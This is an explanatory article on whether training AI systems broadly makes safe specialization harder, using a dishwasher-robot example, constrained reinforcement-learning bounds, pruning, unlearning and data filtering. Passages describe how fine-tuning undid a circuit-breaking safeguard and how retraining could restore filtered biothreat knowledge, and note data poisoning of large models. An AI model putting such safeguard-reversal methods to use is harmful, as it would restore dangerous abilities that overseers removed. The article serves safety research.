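# Does broader generality make it harder to specialize AI systems safely?

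## What it means to specialize an AI system safely

Specializing an AI system means producing a system that does one job, or a small family of related jobs, well. Engineers can build such a system from scratch, but they often start with a general one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and notes that developers frequently adapt them to particular domains. For instance, a developer might train a general model further on a large collection of X-ray images.

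Specializing an AI system safely means getting a job done within the limits on harm that usually come with the job. Researchers disagree about whether starting with a broad system makes this easier or harder, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use "safe" to mean several different things.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) discusses a home robot that helps with cooking, cleaning and repairs. Suppose a company owns such a robot and wants a version that only unloads dishwashers.

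### The job and its limits

A task is one job in one environment, with its own goal, dynamics (how things there respond to an action) and safety limits. Unloading a dishwasher in one kitchen is a different task from unloading one with a sticking lower rack in a home where a toddler plays on the floor, even if both owners would describe the job the same way. A task prior is the distribution of tasks a system was trained for. It is concentrated if it covers a few similar dishwashers, and diffuse if it covers dishwashers, stoves, laundry and leaking taps. Breadth is the variety of tasks a system was trained on or can do. A generalist is a system meant for many kinds of task, and a specialist is one meant for a single task or a small family of tasks.

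The robot acts according to a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. Training improves the policy using a reward, a score that might go up with each plate that reaches the right shelf. A constraint is a separate limit on harm or cost, such as a cap on broken dishes. The cap applies no matter how many plates the robot shelves. If the company instead subtracted points for each broken dish, a fast enough robot could make up the lost points by shelving more plates.

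Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, give this a standard mathematical form. Each task has a reward function $r$ and a constraint function $c$. Running a policy $\pi$ yields two totals:

$$V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad V_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

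Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The aim is to maximize $V_r(\pi)$ while keeping $V_c(\pi)\geq 0$. A policy that meets this constraint is feasible for the task, and one that satisfies $V_c(\pi)\geq\xi$ for some positive $\xi$ has a safety margin of $\xi$. Feasibility depends on both the policy and the task, since a grip that is safe for mugs may break wine glasses.

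The $\mathbb{E}$ in the formula stands for an average over many runs. A cap of one broken dish per hundred loads, on average, still permits an occasional load with many broken dishes. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object that most existing work limits only averages like this, which allows violations at particular moments. They require the constraint to hold at every step, with high probability. Two methods called "safe" can therefore offer quite different guarantees.

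An AI system's success at a task is weak evidence that it respects safety limits. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked nine robot policies on simulated kitchen tasks against rules such as a ceiling on contact force and a ban on pushing nearby objects by more than 5 millimetres. Between 38 and 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one rule. Among five policies tested under identical conditions, the success rate ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the share of safe runs stayed at around half. The tasks or thresholds may explain some of the violations, since in one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule.

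Other limits are hard to write as numbers. Sinha and colleagues separate physical constraints, such as avoiding collisions, from semantic ones, which depend on what objects are and what people do with them. Their examples of semantic violations include leaving a blanket on a space heater and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The dishwasher robot could similarly leave a clean knife where the toddler can reach it, and nobody can list every such violation in advance.

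### How systems learn from many tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, describe multitask reinforcement learning as the search for a single policy that performs well across a distribution of tasks. The household robot, for example, would use one policy to stack plates and fold shirts. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that such a policy can perform well on average and still do poorly on the difficult tasks.

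Meta-learning also trains across many tasks, but it aims to learn the next one quickly. After practice on a hundred dishwashers, the robot might need only ten loads to master an unfamiliar model. Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, call what carries over a "learned prior". This is a distribution over possible solutions, unlike a task prior, which is a distribution over problems. In their illustration, an image classifier keeps the layers that detect generic features and changes only the higher ones for each new set of categories. Li and colleagues distinguish methods that adapt by adjusting the policy's parameters from methods that keep them fixed and infer the task from experience, as when the robot pulls the rack, meets resistance and switches to a firmer pull.

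A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data, a stage called pre-training, and then adapt to many uses. Fine-tuning is further training of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a smaller, more specific dataset. For the household robot, that dataset might be recordings of people remotely controlling robots to unload dishwashers. The household robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a foundation model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements.

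Meta-learning theory is a natural way to think about foundation models, but it fits them only loosely. The theory typically assumes that old and new tasks come from the same distribution. Nobody can write down that distribution for a model whose training data include much of the internet, and Sinha and colleagues ask what it would even mean for a situation to fall outside such data.

### Three measures of safety

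Adaptation means changing a trained system, using data or experience from a new task, so that it does that task well. Violations during adaptation are the harms that occur in the process. The strictest standard is safe exploration, which requires every policy tried, including the early ones, to stay within a safety limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety during learning this way and specifies that the limit applies to each policy's average cost, so a single run can still exceed it.

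Violations by the finished specialist are the harms it causes in use, after it has stopped learning. Most people mean this kind of harm when they ask whether a product is safe.

The remaining measure is the amount of testing needed to show that the specialist is safe. If the robot breaks something in a fraction $p$ of its loads, the chance of $n$ clean loads in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that $p$ is below one in a thousand, testers need $0.999^n\leq 0.05$, or about 3,000 loads without a breakage. At ten minutes a load, that is 500 hours of testing for one kitchen. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that a guarantee for new tasks has to allow for the uncertainty from testing only some of the possible tasks and the uncertainty from seeing only some runs of each. Testing can also do damage, and Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing "unsafe by definition, time-consuming,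 and costly".

A specialist can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the company lets its robot practise freely in a test kitchen. The robot smashes four hundred glasses during practice, but the finished machine hardly ever breaks anything. That much breakage may be acceptable in a test kitchen but not in a customer's home with people nearby. Now suppose the company allows only small changes to the policy, at low speed, with a supervisor ready to stop the robot. Nothing breaks during practice, but all the practice dishes were stoneware, and in use the robot grips wine glasses as if they were mugs. Or the robot may be harmless both in practice and in use but still accept any spoken instruction, as the original household model did. The company then has to test what happens when someone tells it to light the stove, in all the ways a person might phrase the request.

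*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) compared behavior during and after training in simulation, measuring how far four training methods exceeded a cost limit as they learned. In one task, a humanoid figure had to run without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, the worst by more than the limit itself on average. The method that stayed within the limit throughout barely learned to run. These policies were trained from scratch, so the result is not evidence about breadth. It does show that final scores can leave out most of the harm, and that a system that stays within its limit throughout training may have learned very little.

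### Three routes to a specialist

The company could train a network from scratch on narrow data, using only recordings of a few hundred dishwasher loads.

It could adapt the generalist by fine-tuning the household model on the same recordings. Sinha and colleagues describe a tension in this kind of training between preserving broad abilities and reaching the safety and performance that a particular use requires. A dishwasher robot doesn't need to know how to fry an egg, but the training that erases this skill might also erase what the model had learned about knives and toddlers.

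Alternatively, it could narrow the general model. One technique is distillation, which Bengio and colleagues describe as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". A small network would learn to unload a dishwasher by imitating the household model. Other techniques are meant to remove unwanted skills directly from the large model.

These routes can overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the possibility of using a generalist to produce artificial training data for a narrow system. A network trained on such data starts from scratch, but much of what it learns comes from the generalist.

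### Two expectations about breadth

Many researchers expect breadth to make safety harder because there is more behavior to rule out. A network that has only ever unloaded dishwashers can't light a stove, so nobody needs to suppress that skill or test for it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* argues that attackers have more opportunities to misuse a robot that can do more. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that making systems more general pushes them into more complex settings, which bring their own hazards. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), developers of narrow systems had to decide the limits of the task, where the data came from and how to measure behavior before they could build anything, while developers of general-purpose systems can deploy them without answering these questions. Ni and Kamgarpour proved that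 the amount of experience needed for safe adaptation in their setting depends on how complex the distribution of tasks is.

The opposite view is that breadth gives a specialist knowledge that helps it cope with surprises. A robot that has seen only one kitchen's crockery has little knowledge to draw on when it encounters a cracked glass. The evidence for this view comes largely from robotics. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, compared fine-tuned generalist policies with policies trained from scratch on a single task. On 16 simulated tasks, the fine-tuned policies were clearly better in 3 under ordinary conditions and in 10 when the experimenters changed the conditions. *Openpi Comet* (2025), an entry in a competition on 50 long household chores, similarly reports that training on a single task gave the lowest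 average success, and that more chores had successful runs as training expanded to 7, 10 and then 50 tasks.

Both of these robot studies measured success but did not count safety violations, and the kitchen results of Fan and colleagues show how much success and safety can differ. A robot can also fail at a task without breaking anything. In one of the TRI team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot did much worse than the single-task robot, largely because it never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 runs.

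The two expectations are also compatible. With greater breadth, the finished dishwasher robot could break fewer things in unfamiliar kitchens but need more testing before anyone can vouch for it.

### Breadth, capability and size

People who argue about general systems often confuse breadth, capability and size. Breadth is how varied a system's tasks are, capability is how well it does a given task, and size is the number of weights in the model. The best-known general models are broad, capable and large, which makes it easy to blame one property for the effects of another.

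A specialized AI system can still be very large or highly capable. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. By this definition, a system that only recommends content is specialized, even if it has trillions of weights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites protein-structure prediction as a narrow domain in which AI is significantly more competent than people. Some of the case against general systems is about size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that more weights make a model more vulnerable to data poisoning, the planting of malicious examples in its training data. An enormous model that performed only one task would have that weakness too. Their separate argument, that varied training data make malicious examples harder to spot, is about breadth.

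Breadth is hard to measure because it is unclear what counts as one task or use. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask whether a language model that translates posts on a social network has the use "social media", "translation" or merely "next-token prediction". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow, although a car that drives in snow, in traffic and at night faces many different tasks in the sense defined above. A definition based on what users can request would also class the company's household robot as a specialist if the company disabled every command except "unload the dishwasher", even though the network inside could still light the stove.

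The robot studies do not fully isolate breadth either. The TRI team kept the network design fixed, which rules out one rival explanation, but its generalists had also trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations that were not used to train the single-task policies. *Openpi Comet* kept the training recipe the same as the number of tasks rose, but adding tasks also added demonstrations. Either result could reflect the quantity of data as well as its variety. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same network on equal numbers of demonstrations, one on dishwashers alone and the other on a hundred chores. It would then adapt both with the same new dishwasher data and compare breakages during and after adaptation, along with the number of test loads needed to verify each.

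## Choosing a starting point: a narrow system or a general one cut down

A company that wants a dishwashing robot that can't light a stove can either build one without using a generalist model or start from the household model and remove abilities.

### The case for leaving abilities out

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that limiting what a system knows can make it less dangerous. The paper breaks agency into intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions available to the system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). It argues that dangerous agency requires all three, so developers can lower the risk by reducing any one of them. Confining a system's knowledge to one domain reduces its intelligence in this sense. For example, a dishwasher robot that has never learned how people persuade one another is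 unlikely to be able to persuade its owner to do something, whatever its goals.

The paper lists narrow knowledge alongside other measures, such as permitting fewer actions and planning only a short way ahead. Those other measures don't require a narrow network. The company could load the full household model into a machine bolted to the floor beside the dishwasher and limit it to plans a few seconds long. The machine would still know how to light a stove but could not reach one. Narrow knowledge matters more if someone might later undo the other limits, for instance by installing the same software in a robot with wheels. Narrow knowledge does little to prevent harm within the domain, since a robot that knows only about dishes and cutlery can still drop a knife.

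El-Mhamdi and colleagues defend specialization partly by answering the usual arguments for generality. One argument is that narrow, repetitive work bores and harms people, which they think is irrelevant to machines. Another is that companies gain by combining many services in one system. They reply that integration spreads risk, and cite the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud, which may have endangered customers well beyond the institutions the attackers targeted. A flaw in one household model could similarly reach every specialized system that companies derive from it.

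The argument they find most compelling is statistical. Suppose the company wants to estimate the force needed to pull out the rack on each of ten unrelated dishwashers. The obvious method is to estimate each force from that machine's own measurements. Under standard assumptions about the noise, a result called Stein's paradox shows that pooling all the measurements and pulling the ten estimates toward a common value gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true forces are. This holds for any three or more quantities, even unrelated ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that pooling can take much more computation, and that the argument depends on all the data being safe to learn from, when some may be private or poisoned. The guarantee also covers only the total error over all ten dishwashers. The estimate for any one of them can get worse, which is a problem for a company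 that sells a robot for that model alone, because it gains nothing from better accuracy on the other nine.

### When narrow training fails

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether small networks could learn a difficult skill from examples of that skill alone. They invented a task called compositional multitask sparse parity, which uses strings of 0s and 1s. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

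Each string begins with control bits, which specify the problem, and continues with task bits, which hold the data. Each control bit has its own fixed set of positions among the task bits, and no two sets overlap. When a single control bit is on, the answer is the parity of the bits at its positions. Michaud and colleagues call this an atomic task. When several control bits are on, the task is composite, and the answer is the parity of the bits at all their positions. The training data contains only strings and answers, so the network has to learn which positions matter.

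For example, suppose there are two control bits, A and B, and four task bits, 1 0 1 1. A refers to positions 1 and 3, and B to positions 2 and 4.

| Control bits that are on | Task bits that count | Number of 1s | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The composite answer is the parity of the two atomic answers, 0 and 1, so a network that can already do A and B has little left to learn.

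The main experiment used four control bits, 64 task bits and four positions for each control bit, so the composite task depended on 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic tasks and the composite one, and another 40 on the composite task alone, with a limit of two billion examples per network. In the first group, 27 networks learned the composite task, typically with fewer than 200 million examples. None in the second group learned it. The robot studies in the previous section could not separate the variety of data from its quantity. Here quantity can't explain the result, because the second group had the same limit and trained only on examples of the composite task.

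Parity is hard to learn because finding only some of the positions doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 still does no better than chance, since the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but the atomic tasks let a network find them four at a time, and there are only 635,376 ways to choose four.

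Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of neurons then computes the atomic parities and the second combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer did do worse on the mixture. Of 40, 19 learned the composite task, and they took longer. Widening that layer to match the deeper network's number of weights didn't help, and 16 of 40 succeeded. But even these shallow networks did better than deep ones trained on the composite task alone, so the second layer doesn't fully explain why training on the mixture helps.

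Breadth helped in this experiment, but every additional task was a component of the target task. By analogy, a dishwasher robot might need separate practice at gripping plates, sliding racks and opening cupboards, but the experiment gives no reason to teach it to fry an egg. A developer who could list the component skills might train on those and still end up with a fairly narrow system. For a job like writing software, the list would be long and hard to draw up. Training on a very broad collection of text is one way to cover the components without knowing what they are.

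Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that in many fields, developers can already train good specialists on data from a single domain. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad corpus of text.

### Cutting skills out of a trained network

If a specialist does need broad training, its developer can try to remove the surplus skills afterwards. Pruning deletes parts of a network, such as individual neurons. Michaud and colleagues start with examples of the skill they want to keep. They switch off one neuron at a time, by setting its weights to zero, and measure how much the network's average error on those examples changes. The size of the change is the neuron's ablation score:

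$$s_g=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x;\theta),y)-L(f(x;\theta_g^*),y)\right]\right|$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\theta$ is its full set of weights, and $\theta_g^*$ is the same set with neuron $g$ switched off. $L$ is the error on an example $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. Neurons with low scores contribute little to the wanted skill, so Michaud and colleagues delete those first. They then briefly train what is left on that skill to repair the damage.

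This would work cleanly if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks. One consisted of atomic tasks A, B and C and their composite, ABC, and the other of D, E and F and their composite, DEF. They then tried to keep ABC and remove DEF. In many networks, they could still recover some of the performance on DEF after deleting as many neurons as they could while preserving ABC. Certain neurons had high ablation scores for both families, even though the families had no positions in common. This entanglement varied with the random weights a network started from, and in some networks pruning did remove DEF permanently.

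Entanglement is unsurprising, because ordinary training rewards correct answers, not keeping skills in separate parts of the network. Another proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks need to represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons. That would suggest that entanglement gets worse as a network of fixed size learns more skills. Michaud and colleagues varied the networks' width and starting weights but not the number of skill families, so their experiment is not evidence that entanglement grows with breadth.

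They had more success when they trained the network further on ABC before pruning it, with an added penalty on the size of each neuron's weights. This training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x;\theta),y)\right]+\lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

The inner sum runs over the weights $\theta_i$ that belong to neuron $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. A neuron that doesn't help with ABC adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks its weights toward zero. Because of the square root, training tends to eliminate whole neurons instead of shrinking every neuron slightly. After 10,000 training steps with this penalty, Michaud and colleagues could prune more of the network without losing ABC, and they could not recover DEF at any level of pruning.

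They also compared pruning with distillation and training from scratch as ways to make a small specialist. The narrow task was to classify only the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and was 98.7 percent accurate. Every specialist had to reach 97 percent. For a given number of neurons, pruning needed fewer training examples to reach that accuracy than the other two methods did. Pruning could also reach it with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not do reliably.

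For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion weights, and compared the results with models trained from scratch on Python and models distilled from an eight-billion-weight Llama model. At a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models had substantially lower error. One of them had lost half its neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers, yet after 5,365 steps of further training it predicted Python as well as the original.

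These comparisons favor pruning partly because they leave out the cost of training the general model, so they are a good guide for a company that already has one. They provide little evidence about safety, because Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit or language models on anything outside the narrow job. A pruned Python model might still contain unrelated knowledge, such as cake recipes, or harmful knowledge.

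When Michaud and colleagues deleted randomly chosen parts of the language model instead of the lowest-scoring ones, the model recovered almost equally well. Their scoring method evidently did not find a distinct set of "Python neurons" to keep. They had to estimate the scores for the language model because testing every neuron individually would have taken too much computation. If random deletion works as well as selective deletion, success at the narrow job does not show that pruning has removed the unwanted skills.

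It may also be impossible to divide general models up this way. Michaud and colleagues distinguish two accounts of why such models are capable. If a model is a large collection of task-specific circuits, a developer should in principle be able to extract the ones a job needs. If its ability comes from a single unified algorithm, it may be hard to make a narrow version that does the job equally well.

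Unlearning leaves the network's structure in place and trains it to lose a particular skill or body of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a leading method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful topics produce scrambled activity inside the network while harmless topics produce the usual activity. Circuit breaking suppressed knowledge related to biological threats well in ordinary tests, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. That is a serious weakness in a starting point for specialized systems, because a company would next fine-tune the model on unrelated material.

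### Keeping material out of training

Developers can avoid having to remove a skill by never teaching it. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered material about biological threats. Their full filter started with a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier model checked the rest and rejected those that seemed to be about the unwanted topic. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms. All the models trained on the same amount of text.

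The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back. The models also substantially resisted deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of the missing material over 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. This was still a small attack, which took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's main difficulty would be collecting good enough data.

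Filters that accept or reject whole documents can miss stray fragments of unwanted text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. They filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. At the largest size, 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The document-filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth. Filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models,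 which is encouraging for its use at still larger sizes.

Each experiment produced a general model with one subject missing, not a specialist. Filtering removes only what the developer thought to exclude, whereas a network trained only on dishwashers lacks every skill that its data don't support, including harmful ones that nobody thought of.

Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions correctly when given a passage containing the missing information, so a specialist that can search the web could look up much of what its developer left out. Adding circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defenses withstood supplied passages and retraining together. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies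 such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. If so, a filter could keep a household robot from learning the recipe for a poison but could not stop it from obeying anyone who speaks to it.

Filtering is also harder when the unwanted skill overlaps with a wanted one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question and gives the example of hacking and defending against hackers. Two months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI provided some evidence when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made the model by giving an earlier general model, Kimi K3, much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

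*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. The company traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the general data from an earlier stage. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with both included. In the test, each model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

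The version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal therefore doubled the failure rate but left more than four fifths of the improvement over K3 in place. Moonshot wanted only to avoid advancing what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, the removal dropped the model below a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 percent.

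The most natural explanation for the small effect is that writing an exploit relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model trained only to write software could have the same overlap, so breadth may not be the cause. Comparing this result with the earlier filtering experiments is also unfair, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered everything their models ever read, while Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. The released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Moonshot compared the model with and without the removal only on hacking, so it is unclear how much the removal weakened its other abilities.

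### Which starting point suits which job

Training from scratch on narrow data is the best choice when the job has plenty of task-specific data and the developer can identify and teach the skills it requires. This approach is especially attractive if outsiders will be able to download or modify the finished system, because they can't restore a skill it never had. It may also be easier to show that a narrow system is safe. However, a narrow system knows little about anything its designers didn't anticipate.

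Cutting down a general model makes more sense when data for the narrow task are scarce and a good general model is available. Pruning looks better than distillation for making a small model on a limited budget, at least in the experiments so far. The developer should then check whether unwanted skills remain and whether a little retraining brings them back, since good performance on the intended task is no evidence either way.

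Filtering is mainly an option for companies that train their own base models. A firm that buys the household model can't change what the model has already learned, though it can choose a supplier that filtered the training data. Filtering is most promising when the unwanted ability depends on specialized facts that the job doesn't require.

A company that keeps the model on its own servers has the cheaper option of leaving it general and restricting what users can ask of it. That protection lasts only as long as the company controls access to the weights.

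For the dishwasher robot, the choice depends on how closely the unwanted skills are tied to the knowledge that keeps people safe. The company wants a machine that can't light a stove but can still predict that a hot one will melt a plastic bowl. If the company can't remove the skill without losing the knowledge, it may be safer to keep the whole model and limit what the robot can reach.

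## Estimating the cost of safe adaptation from the spread of tasks

A company that keeps the general household model still has to adapt it to a customer's kitchen. The model can practice quickly and harmlessly in a simulator, but practice in the kitchen is slow, and every early attempt can break a real glass. The company would like to know in advance how much practice a safe adaptation will take, and whether training the model on so many kinds of job increases that amount.

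Meta-learning theory gives upper and lower bounds on how much experience a method needs. Roughly, this amount grows with the number of different tasks the robot might be facing.

### Counting the tasks in a prior

Theorists usually model a task with safety limits as a constrained Markov decision process. It adds sets of states $S$ and actions $A$, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ to the reward $r$, constraint $c$ and discount factor $\gamma$ introduced earlier. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim is still to maximize $V_r$ while keeping $V_c\geq 0$. In Ni and Kamgarpour's version, $c$ lies between −1 and 1 at every step, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the total $V_c$ lies between −10 and 10.

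The tasks in a family share their states and actions but can differ in the rest. The distance between two tasks is the largest of these differences:

$$d(i,j)=\max\{\Delta_r,\ \Delta_c,\ \Delta_\rho,\ \Delta_P\}$$

Here $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_c$ are the largest gaps in reward and constraint for any state and action. The other two terms use total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. $\Delta_\rho$ is the total variation between the distributions of starting states, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total variation between the transition distributions for any state and action. If two dishwashers are identical except that a firm pull frees the lower rack 95 percent of the time on one and 80 percent of the time on the other, their distance is 0.15.

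That is a large distance, because small differences add up over a run. For any policy, $V_r$ and $V_c$ can each change by up to $L\cdot d(i,j)$ from one task to the other, where $L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$. At $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 190. For a distance of 0.15, the bound is 28.5, which is more than the whole range of $V_c$, so it guarantees nothing about safety. To be sure that a policy's constraint total changes by no more than 0.1, the company would need two tasks within about 0.0005 of each other.

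The measure is also crude because it takes the largest difference between two tasks, wherever that occurs. Two kitchens that differ only in a jammed drawer can be far apart by this measure, even if the robot never opens the drawer and the same policy suits both.

Given a distance between tasks, the covering number $C_\eta(D,\delta)$ is the smallest number of reference tasks such that a task drawn from the prior $D$ has at least a $1-\delta$ chance of lying within $\eta$ of one of them. Suppose no two dishwashers in a catalogue are within $\eta$ of each other. If the catalogue lists 1,000 equally common models, covering 99.9 percent of customers takes 999 reference tasks. If instead half of all customers own the most popular model, a quarter own the next, an eighth the one after that, and so on without end, ten are enough. A prior can therefore include infinitely many tasks and still be concentrated,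 provided most of them are rare. In both cases, the remaining customers, about one in a thousand, get no guarantee.

### From the covering number to an amount of practice

The method of Ni and Kamgarpour begins in simulation, where constraint violations do no harm. It samples tasks from the prior and picks a set of reference tasks that covers nearly all of the prior. For each reference task, it computes a near-optimal policy and the reward and constraint totals that policy should produce. It also computes one cautious policy that satisfies every task's constraints with margin $\xi$.

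In the real task, the method starts with the cautious policy. It then tries the other policies one at a time, most promising first, blending each in gradually so that the robot stays within its limit (the next section explains how). If the totals measured in the real kitchen differ from the predicted totals by more than chance and the coarseness of the cover can explain, the method discards that policy and tries the next one.

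A rough calculation gives the cost of this search. The regret after $K$ runs is the total reward the robot has lost compared with always using the best feasible policy. Suppose the robot tries $C$ candidates for about $K/C$ runs each. An average over $n$ runs is uncertain by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a poor candidate can hide a loss of that size on each of its $n$ runs, for a total of about $\sqrt{n}$. Over all the candidates that comes to $C\sqrt{K/C}=\sqrt{CK}$. The full theorem is

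$$\text{Regret}(K)\leq\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\sqrt{C_\eta K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\xi}+\frac{\eta K}{\xi(1-\gamma)^3}\right)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The second term comes from the coarseness of the cover. Even the best candidate was made for a neighboring task, so it loses a little on every run, however long the robot continues.

Dividing by $K$ gives the average loss per run. For that to be about $\varepsilon$, the second term requires a cover as fine as $\eta=\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$, and the first requires about $C/(\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ runs. Each run lasts around $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the number of samples, or steps of interaction with the real task, is

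$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{C_{\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}(D,\delta)}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}\right)$$

With high probability, every policy the robot tries during adaptation is feasible. A more diffuse prior makes adaptation take longer but doesn't relax the safety limit.

The theorem holds "with high probability", but the guaranteed probability falls slightly as breadth grows. It is at least $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln C$. With $\delta=0.001$, that is about 95 percent if $C$ is 10 and 87 percent if $C$ is 100,000. The company can raise the probability again by choosing a smaller $\delta$, but the number of simulated tasks it must sample grows as $C/\delta^2$, so greater breadth also requires more pretraining.

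### What doubling the spread does

Suppose tasks vary in $d$ independent ways, such as the stiffness of the rack or the weight of the crockery, and that each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The covering number then grows as $(\sigma/\eta)^d$. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore doubles the covering number if one thing varies, and multiplies it by $2^5 = 32$ if five do.

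The margin $\xi$ and the tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ each appear twice in the sample bound, in the denominator and in the fineness of the cover, so halving either one multiplies the bound by $4\times 2^d$. The planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps ahead the robot must consider, also appears twice.

| Change | Cost when one thing varies | Cost when five things vary |
|---|---|---|
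| Double the spread $\sigma$ | × 2 | × 32 |
| Halve the safety margin $\xi$ | × 8 | × 128 |
| Halve the tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ | × 8 | × 128 |
| Double the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ | × 256 | × 1,048,576 |

According to these bounds, a thin safety margin makes safe adaptation hard for a narrow family of tasks and much harder for a family that varies in many ways, because the effects of breadth and a thin margin compound.

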